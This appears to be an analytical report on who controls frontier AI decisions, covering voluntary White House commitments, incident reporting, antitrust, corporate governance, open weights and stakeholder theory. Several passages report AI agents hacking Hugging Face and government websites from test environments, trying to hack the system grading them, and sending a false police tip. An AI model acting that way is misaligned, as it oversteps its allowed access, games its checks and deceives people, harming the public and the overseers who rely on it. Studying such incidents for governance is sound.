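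| Report an incident | The company, except where state law requires a report | California can fine a large developer that fails to report; a federal task force also demands reports | Officials; the public if somebody discloses it |

Foreign governments have some power too. The European Commission, for example, can restrict a model in the EU under the AI Act, but a company can comply and still sell the model elsewhere.

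Decisions about releasing models draw the most public attention, and the federal government has a testing programme for them. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release but may also decline, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House chose not to publish the testing framework, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are demanding or whether officials treat every company alike.

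A check at release can also come too late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Hiscott and colleagues note that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked companies from inside test environments that were supposed to be secure. Toh (2026) therefore argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to tell California about risks from models they use internally, but the state cannot forbid that use.

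"The company" in the table often means a few executives. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring new models well enough during tests. Managers told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees did not have the authority to delay the tests.

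### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI developer, xAI. Going by the accounts in Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company agreed to:

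- set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems they should not;
- hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- form an independent committee of its board to review the internal and external reports.

Each company therefore designs its own controls, chooses the auditor who checks them, and receives the auditor's findings. Görgen objects that no public authority gets the reports or can impose sanctions. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that break it, but didn't say what they would be. According to the agreement, though, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

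The original agreement had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the auditor is due to be hired a month before the standards are due, a company could write the standards with its auditor's advice and then have the same auditor assess it against them.

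The 2026 agreement is more specific than the voluntary safety commitments the Biden administration secured from seven companies in 2023. Some of those commitments called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 agreement specifies who will do the auditing, but not who will hold the companies accountable.

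A voluntary promise can also have legal effects that its signatories did not intend. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, and a public promise that the company never meant to keep might count as deception. An auditor's written warning would make it hard for directors to claim in a later lawsuit that they had not known about a danger. But in both cases somebody has to choose to sue, usually after harm has occurred. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

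Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, a professor at the same university, was more favourable, and thought the agreement balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. He may be right that engineers inside a company can improve a safety technique faster than a regulator can write a rule. That is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but it doesn't justify reporting the results only to their own boards.

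### Incident reports that are "not optional"

Two weeks after the signing, the administration took a stricter position on one of the six decisions. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials, responded that AI companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and warned that this process "is not optional."

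The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

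A reporting law would normally define an incident and set a deadline and a penalty, as the California and New York laws do. Without such a law, the task force has to rely on the government's other powers, such as prosecution, government contracts and export controls. These can be persuasive. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted, had good reason to take a warning seriously. But officials who enforce a demand this way can be lenient with companies they like and harsh with others, and a company that thinks it has been treated unfairly has no statute to cite.

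OpenAI's record shows why the timing matters. In June 2026, one of its agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox. That delay of at least ten days is more than three times the 72 hours that New York's RAISE Act will allow for reports to the state from January.

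A reporting deadline doesn't help with incidents that a company doesn't notice. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also entered websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would define how developers should report incidents. If the federal government doesn't define this, the companies' definition may become the usual one.

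### Amodei's plan to slow down

Some people who hold these decision rights say competition prevents them from using the rights well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing the development of more capable models. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand them. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, attacked targets nobody had assigned them, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

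His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its offices and systems, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed within a day. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

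The first step would let evaluators learn about the company's decisions, but Amodei does not propose to give them a veto. They would check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents and help to assess its models and training methods. This could still matter a great deal, because no company will slow down based on a promise from its rivals that nobody can verify.

The second step would move decisions from single companies to a group of them. Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Slowing every company equally protects the leader, because if every company halves its pace, a follower that was six months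 behind needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position. In August, Amodei said he preferred to slow the best models while challengers carry on, which would avoid this problem. Whether an agreement protects the leader would therefore depend more on its details than on its purpose.

Anthropic could slow down without anyone else's consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) reports the company's response that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. That is plausible when several rivals are close behind. But any company in a race can use this argument to excuse itself, so it deserves more weight when the company is visibly working for a binding rule that would cover everyone.

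### Do rivals need an antitrust exemption?

Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which in the United States rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced an antitrust bill on the question in July 2026.

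The argument for an exemption starts from the companies' incentives. Suppose two developers can each race or slow down. If both race, each gets a payoff of 5, because the danger of an accident reduces what winning is worth. If both slow down, each gets 8. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does (10 beats 8, and 5 beats 2), so both race and get 5 instead of 8. A binding agreement to slow down would get each of them 8, and the public would gain too if an accident could hurt other people.

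Safety is a poor defence in court for an agreement between AI developers to delay better models. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. An AI developer's lawyers would probably advise caution about a pact to delay models, even if it might prevent a disaster.

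The argument against an exemption is that companies in an ordinary cartel have the same incentives. Two companies can both do better by agreeing to keep prices high instead of cutting them, just as they can by agreeing to slow down instead of racing, but the price agreement comes at their customers' expense. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the commentator Erick Erickson quotes Sacks telling the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Erickson thinks the best evidence for Sacks's view is Amodei's remark that antitrust law makes it helpful for the government to mediate or enable the companies' discussions. He believes Amodei wants officials present because the talks would otherwise be illegal.

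The remark fits that reading, but an executive who wants to obey the law might also say it. A company planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to publish an essay about it or ask officials to attend. A better reason for suspicion is that companies have misused this kind of cooperation before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution control to delay the technology instead of competing to develop it. The case ended in a settlement that barred them from such agreements. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether companies are cooperating to develop a technology responsibly or to avoid spending money on it.

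Much of what Amodei wants needs no exemption. Rivals can usually share research on safety techniques, and they can lobby together for a law. If Congress limits how fast companies can develop AI, a company that obeys the limit is not conspiring. Mowshowitz lists such a limit, meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, among Amodei's November principles for legislation. Companies need an exemption mainly for private agreements about how fast to develop or release models, and those agreements are also the most likely to harm customers.

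The one advantage of private agreements is speed. If Amodei is right about the next six to twelve months, a law may come too late. Congress could reduce the danger with a narrow exemption that covers only named safety measures, requires companies to file every agreement with the government, excludes prices and customers, and expires after a year or two. But the exemption would only permit an agreement, not require one, so a developer that refused to join, or left when it fell behind, could carry on racing, as could any Chinese developer.

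### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI both have bodies above their executives that are supposed to put the public before profit. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and the arrangement Anthropic published in 2023 increased that number in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They can't directly order a halt to training, so they would have to elect directors willing to do it or replace those who weren't. They also depend on the company for much of their information.

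Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. This clause will matter more if the company sells shares to the public, as it was preparing to do in autumn 2026. New investors who paid a price based on expected rapid growth may object if the board delays a profitable model. Their influence would depend on how many votes their shares carry and whether the founders and employees keep enough votes to block a change.

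The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove the company's directors. That right does not depend on the size of its stake, which was about 26 percent after a restructuring in October 2025. The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can stop the release of a model. On paper, this is a stronger power than any held by Anthropic's trustees, because the committee can act on a single model without changing the board. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves.

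OpenAI's non-profit board used a power of this kind in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, because employees and investors could destroy the company's value by leaving. A trust or foundation that wanted to stop a major model would face the same threat, with much more money now at stake.

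Companies sometimes voluntarily hold back a model. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House signing, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a decision came from a safety committee, a worried executive or a lawyer, so they cannot predict whether the company would do it again if a rival were ahead.

A company can give away shares without giving away control. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion. With earlier pledges from founders and employees, about a fifth of its shares are meant for the public good. The money could do a lot of good, but its beneficiaries would gain no say over which models Anthropic trains. Altman has floated the idea of giving the US government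 5 percent of OpenAI. That might give the government some influence, but it would also lose money whenever it restricted one of the company's products.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can also give up control by publishing a model's weights. Users can then adapt the model to a local language or a hospital's records, and keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. People who share Sacks's fear of centralised AI like open weights mainly because no company can cut users off.

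Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, even if someone finds that the model can help build a biological weapon. Users can also remove many safeguards by training the model further. A company that keeps the weights to itself can cut off anyone who misuses the model and fix a fault for everyone at once. It also decides who gets an account, sees much of what customers do, and can withdraw a model that their businesses depend on.

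A company can open a closed model later but cannot undo that decision, so waiting has some value whenever tests might reveal a danger. Suppose that the public loses 10 units of benefit if the company waits three months, that a dangerous release would do 1,000 units of harm, and that three months of testing would catch 80 percent of dangerous models. Waiting is worthwhile if the probability of danger is more than 10 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how two reasonable people can disagree about publication because one puts the probability of danger at 0.5 percent and the other at 3 percent.

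Restricting access to the best models may only delay the spread of their capabilities. According to the Alpena News column, open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model today could be freely available in about four months, unless open-weight developers choose not to publish it. The delay can still be useful if companies use it to repair software or prepare defences. It also means that open weights do not put everyone on equal terms, because the leading developers keep the newest capabilities to themselves for a while.

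Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over who can use it, but chipmakers, cloud companies and the governments that control chip exports can still restrict access to the hardware needed to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. If an AI chip holds 200 gigabytes, one copy needs five chips just to store the weights, plus more memory to run. A university can afford that. Running a thousand copies as agents would take at least 5,000 chips, which few organisations own, so most would have to rent them from a cloud company.

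### Governments as gatekeepers

In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive restricting foreign access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic responded by taking two models offline for everyone, including Americans. A restriction on foreigners can easily affect other users too, because an online service often can't be sure where its users are from.

The administration did this in the same year that it declined to regulate frontier models and told the industry to police itself. It had no general power to block an unsafe model, but it could quickly cut off access to one under export law, which was written largely with other goods in mind. Officials already have some of the power that critics of Amodei's testing proposal fear a licensing agency would give them, and they have it without the published tests and appeal procedures that a well-designed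 licensing law could require.

The government could do this because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controls. It could not have withdrawn an open-weight model from foreigners who had already downloaded it. A government that sees a real threat to national security therefore has a strong reason to prefer closed models. A foreign hospital or ministry has no vote in American elections and no influence over Anthropic's board, so it has an equally good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even one that is four months out of date.

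## Who is entitled to a say, and on what grounds

A foreign hospital that relies on an American AI model has a lot at stake in decisions made in Washington and San Francisco, but takes no part in them. A stakeholder is a person or group with a claim to be heard or represented in a decision because of their interest, exposure or knowledge. People offer six main grounds for giving someone a say: the decision affects them, they have to obey the resulting rule, they bear a risk they never agreed to, they know something relevant, they own or built the system, or voters chose them to decide.

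"A say" can mean four different things:

- **Voice:** the decision-maker has to hear the person's information or objections.
- **Consultation:** the decision-maker has to ask for the person's view before deciding, but may then go against it.
- **Vote:** the person's choice counts towards the result under a fixed rule.
- **Veto:** the person can stop the decision alone.

People who agree that AI engineers deserve a say may mean different things by it, such as a hearing or a veto. The table shows how much of a say each ground can justify by itself.

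| Ground | Voice | Consultation | Vote | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Yes | Yes | If the effect is serious | No |
| Being subject to the rule | Yes | Yes | For lasting members of the community | No |
| Bearing risk without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a group, over grave risks |
| Relevant knowledge | Yes | On the facts | No | Only if a law grants it |
| Owning or building the thing | Yes | Yes | Inside the company | Over the use of their own property |
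| Democratic mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within its territory and the law |

Individual vetoes are the hardest to justify because the more people hold one, the more likely it is that someone will use it. Suppose a project needs the agreement of all 5,000 people in a town, and each is independently 99.9 percent likely to agree. The chance that everyone agrees is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent. Vetoes also make existing arrangements harder to change, so one person could keep a danger in place by blocking a new safety rule.

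### The all-affected principle

Most people accept some version of the idea that "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life", as Warren puts it in *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017). *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this idea to systems that influence loans, university admissions and political content, and concludes that citizens should be able to deliberate on the goals of those systems and on how people can seek redress.

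The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a much broader version in 2007. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates it as the principle that a decision should include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. Suppose a town is deciding whether to dump waste in a river. If it votes against dumping, the people downstream are unaffected, so a narrower principle, counting only people affected by the actual outcome, would imply that they had no right to vote. But without their votes, the town may choose to dump.

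Goodin contrasts this with the view that democracy takes existing communities as given. He rejects that view because it provides no democratic objection to a community that denies women or the working class the vote.

The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it includes nearly everyone, and Goodin agrees that it does. He thinks that in an ideal world everybody would vote on everything in one global democracy. He concedes that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about strangers. But he considers it harmless to include people with nothing at stake, since they would vote at random and make no difference.

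That is true only on average. Suppose 10,000 residents vote 52 to 48 percent against a factory, a margin of 400 votes, and a million outsiders with no stake in it vote by tossing coins. The outsiders will rarely split exactly evenly. Their margin has a standard deviation of √1,000,000, or 1,000 votes, so they have about a one in three chance of reversing the residents' decision.

People with a small stake are a harder case than people with none. Suppose the factory saves each of a million customers $2 a year and exposes 5,000 residents to a risk that each would want $500 a year to accept. With one vote each, the customers win by 200 to 1, even though the residents stand to lose $2.5 million a year and the customers stand to gain only $2 million. Angell and Huseby discuss two ways to correct this in *The All Affected Principle*. One is to weight each person's vote by how much the decision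 affects them, which would let the residents win. The other, which they attribute to Goodin and Tanasoca, is to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions, so a resident could use half of it on the factory. The first method requires someone to measure stakes that everyone has a reason to exaggerate. The second avoids this but works only if the same people vote on many decisions.

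The principle is therefore a better guide to whom a government should consult than to who should get a vote. A narrower alternative gives a vote to the people who must obey the rules. Applied to one law at a time, it would oddly give AI companies a vote on a safety law but exclude most of the people the law protects, because they don't have to obey it. Its defenders usually apply it to a whole legal system instead, which gives citizens a vote but leaves out foreigners who could be hurt if the law fails. Even this version has exceptions. Goodin notes that tourists must follow the local road rules but nobody thinks they should vote on them, and suggests that the vote goes to people who intend to stay.

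### Why expertise does not confer authority

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that knowing best does not by itself entitle people to rule. He grants that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know them better than others. But he calls inferring a right to rule from expertise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than the patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Some people think putting AI safety to a vote would be as foolish as voting on a medical diagnosis, but most citizens never consented to their government, so rule by experts would need some other basis.

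Estlund argues that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Qualified views exclude, for example, the belief that one race may rule another, but they include many views that are reasonable and wrong. Even if Catholic doctrine were true, he says, its truth would not entitle a government to use it to justify coercing atheists. Similarly, people who expect an AI catastrophe and people who think it very unlikely trust different scientists, so telling either group that "the experts" have decided gives them little reason to obey.

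He thinks a procedure must be more than fair. A coin toss is fair and much cheaper than an election, but few people would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner he privately believes innocent, because trials tend to reach the right verdict even though they sometimes fail. He thinks democratic decisions can bind people for the same reason, if public discussion makes them better than random.

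The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities also boss people around, and know less than experts. If a panel of economists stops voters from imposing a tariff, he wrote, it protects consumers from the majority. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people around, but said that bosses can be legitimate. Caplan's point shows that majority rule needs a justification as much as rule by experts does, but it doesn't justify rule by experts.

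Estlund himself justifies majority rule by arguing that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a procedure with these merits, and that a wrongful refusal binds people as consent would. This is the most doubtful step in his argument. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* rejects it, and adds that real democracies choose policies no better than a coin toss would. It suggests that reducing the power of the ignorant would be easier to justify than increasing the power of experts. But that would require a test of ignorance, and whoever wrote the test could design it to exclude their opponents.

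Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise on complex political issues is often not robust enough, which is a simpler reason for caution. This is a serious problem for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Engineers can measure how often a model completes a hacking task, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

A legislature can still give experts power. If a law lets a government scientist block a dangerous model, her authority to do so comes from elected representatives, who can take it back. Her knowledge is a good reason to choose her for the job.

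### Owners and builders

A company that owns or builds a model, such as Anthropic, has a strong claim to refuse to train it, sell it or publish its weights, and its customers can refuse to buy. If only willing customers were affected, the company would need little further permission, just as a bakery doesn't need public approval for its recipes. Its claim to decide without that permission weakens when a failure could hurt people who never dealt with the company.

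Anthropic has published a long "constitution" explaining what its model Claude should value. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) calls it sophisticated but says that "Seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy", and that publishing the reasoning doesn't give the company democratic authority to impose it. He would like the public to help draft such documents, though he thinks the best way to arrange this is still unsettled.

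Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman's view that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to act, and replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. Nobody elected Dario Amodei to slow AI down either. Both men are judging how much risk other people should bear, and running a company gives neither of them special authority to decide that.

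### A town beside a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical company wants to store more toxic gas beside a town of 5,000 people. Its engineers calculate that an extra containment wall, costing $3 million, would cut the yearly chance of a serious leak from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The chance of a serious leak over 20 years would fall from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent.

The engineers have a strong claim to be heard, because any decision without their figures would be a guess. But they cannot settle by engineering alone whether the reduction is worth $3 million, and the company that would pay for the wall also pays them. Residents have relevant knowledge too. They may know that freight trains often block the only road out of town, which would make a leak deadlier than the engineers assumed.

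The owners of an AI company can refuse to expand it, since it's their money. They also deserve to be consulted on safety rules that could ruin the business, but ownership doesn't entitle them to expand over everyone else's objections.

The residents have the strongest claim to a say in the decision, because they would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Workers inside the plant face greater danger, but they chose to take a paid job there. That choice may mean little in a town with one large employer. Giving each resident a veto would fail, as calculated above, but residents could refuse collectively by voting on the decision directly or by electing the council.

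The elected council should therefore make the decision, but it may depend on the plant for tax revenue, and it doesn't represent a second town downwind, whose people could breathe the same gas. Publishing the engineers' findings and allowing appeals to a court would help with the first problem, but the second requires a regional or national government that answers to both towns.

### A model that could harm people in every country

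Suppose a company in the United States builds a model whose failure could harm people everywhere. Everyone in the world has a claim to a say, on the grounds that they are affected and that they bear the risk without having consented to it. The American government has a mandate, but it answers only to its own country, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

Everyone else is in the downwind town's position, but with no higher government to turn to. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes the same problem with other decisions that seriously affect outsiders, who have no democratic way to influence a foreign state.

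The United Nations General Assembly includes nearly every country, but it gives Tuvalu the same vote as India, includes governments that nobody freely elected, and mostly passes non-binding resolutions. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The European Commission's power over models ends at the EU's borders. Existing bodies could give people abroad a voice, but none has both a mandate from everyone at risk and the power to stop the model.

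*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that the public could influence global rules either directly, through open consultation, or indirectly, through representatives. Foreign governments are the obvious representatives, and their claim to a say grows with the danger a model poses. Local consumer law can handle a model that gives poor travel advice abroad, but if a model could shut down hospitals in fifty countries, those countries have a reasonable claim to see the test results and comment before release. Giving each of them a veto would go too far, because a rival state could use it simply to hold back American companies.

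Future people have no government to represent them. Goodin suggests giving them guardians, like those who act for young children, and says a good guardian must know the other person's interests and be willing to protect them even when the guardian's own interests differ. The American government could in principle act as guardian for foreigners too. It knows something about their interests, but its officials win elections by serving Americans, so it is doubtful that they would be willing to protect foreigners when those interests conflict.

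### Biased experts, bad governments and slow decisions

A panel of experts is much less reliable if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five experts is right 80 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 94 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80 percent if they all learned the same methods and share every error. In the second case, their unanimity will also make their conclusion look more certain than it is. AI researchers might share errors because people who think AI is too dangerous to build, or not worth building, are less likely to enter the field. A panel should therefore include people from other fields, and say which of its conclusions rest on evidence and which on judgement.

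Elected governments can be short-sighted, since a president gets credit for economic growth now and a successor may get the blame for an accident later. They can also abuse their power. Austin reports that Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against frontier developers if they tried to slow AI development, although no law requires them to develop it quickly. An electoral mandate entitles a government to make rules through known procedures that courts can review, but not to replace those rules with threats.

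Wide participation is slow, but this is a weaker objection to consulting everyone about the rules than about every model. Even if an AI agent were spreading through computer networks within hours, the public would not need to take part in each emergency order. It can help decide beforehand which official may issue one, on what evidence and for how long, and can review the order afterwards.

### What polls show

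American polls find broad support for stronger AI rules, with less agreement about who should be in charge:

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 percent too slowly. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent trusted neither.
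- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".
- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49 percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the companies and 35 percent were unsure. Only 9 percent thought that rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to protect the public.
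- Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a specific arrangement, more than half preferred a public-private or multinational partnership.

Sargent and colleagues treat an answer of "none of the above" as a sign that the respondent has no opinion, but it could also mean that the respondent trusts none of the options. That would fit Quinnipiac's finding that 74 percent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

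People also seem to distinguish knowledge from authority, much as Estlund does. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48 percent wanted the government to do it. 54 percent wanted the government to write the rules, and 53 percent wanted companies to agree on shared rules. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

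Support for a pause depends heavily on the question, so a politician could quote very different figures as the public's view. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", while 47 percent chose to slow down. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 percent favoured pausing both AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Some of them may have objected mainly to data centres. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll in which 63 percent of voters did not want a data centre nearby. In the same poll, only 27 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement chose a pause over continued development while Congress works on rules.

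Austin uses the 86 percent figure to argue that officials have replaced the will of the people with their own preferences. The figure is good evidence that officials are ignoring a popular policy, but a poll does not let the public help make policy. The pollster chooses the questions, and nobody has to act on the answers. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, but the voters could not add their own alternatives or say what the standards should require.

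Better polling solves only part of this problem. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland gave people arguments about AI's benefits and dangers before asking for their views. This should make the answers more considered, but someone other than the respondents still wrote the arguments.

Conversely, people can take part in a decision and dislike the result. *Democratising AI* (2023) says the aim of democratic processes such as referendums, public hearings and citizens' assemblies is for people to accept that the process was fair and well-considered, even if they disagree with the decision. Unlike someone answering a poll, a resident at a hearing on AI standards could ask why the tests cover cyberattacks but not fraud, propose a change and demand an answer from the officials responsible.

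## Whether AI company staff should count as qualified stakeholders

The officials at such a hearing might not know the answer, because the people who designed and ran the tests work for the AI company. Whether those employees should count as qualified stakeholders depends on which of three roles they would have:

- A witness reports what they saw or heard inside the company, such as a failed test or a warning that managers ignored.
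- An expert adviser gives a judgement, for example on how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, or whether a proposed test would detect the danger.
- A holder of decision rights takes part in deciding whether the company may train, release or stop a model.

An engineer at an AI company can be an excellent witness and a useful adviser but a poor choice to make the decision, because each role requires different things. A witness needs to have seen the events firsthand and to be honest. An adviser also needs good judgement about things that have not happened yet, which is much harder to check. Someone who decides for the public needs authority over it, and knowing more than other people doesn't give them that authority, as Estlund argues.

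### What staff can offer

Employees see models months before the public does, and they see incidents the public may never hear about. Outsiders can't always get this information by asking. In 2026, members of Congress questioned Anthropic about three incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office called the company's unwillingness to provide what they had requested "deeply concerning" and asked for a complete timeline. Congress can demand documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for, and an employee could tell it.

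Staff can't report an incident that none of them has noticed, though, and outsiders at Transluce discovered some of OpenAI's.

The argument for using company staff as advisers starts from government's shortage of technical knowledge. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Montreal research institute Mila, says that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is almost entirely inside the companies that governments would regulate. Agencies can't match the companies' salaries, have much smaller budgets, and run into trade secrets when they ask for details. An agency that falls behind can't ask the critical questions, which leaves it open to information capture.

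The shortage is mainly of knowledge about models. An engineer who knows how a model finds flaws in software may know very little about how long a hospital can run without its computers, so a good panel on AI cyberattacks would also need people who run hospitals.

Staff can also refuse to work, which requires no public mandate. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's partnership with the Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). One resignation rarely stops a project, because the company can hire a replacement, but a mass refusal can stop one.

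In 2023, OpenAI staff helped bring Altman back by threatening a mass walkout. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the deal in doubt. Staff therefore already have some power over a developer's decisions, and they can use it to oppose or support the board that oversees the company.

### Reasons to discount what they say

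Frontier developers pay many of their employees partly in shares. If an engineer holds $5 million in shares and a proposed rule would cut the company's value by a tenth, the rule would cost her $500,000, and she might find it hard to ignore that when advising on it. The amounts at stake are growing. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had filed its prospectus by late October.

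An employee's shares do not bias every statement in the same direction. An employee who says the company skipped a safety test will probably lower its value, which goes against their own interest. That claim deserves more weight than the same person's praise for the company's tests. A warning that AI could become dangerously powerful is harder to classify, because it might frighten investors or impress them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics think such warnings raise valuations.

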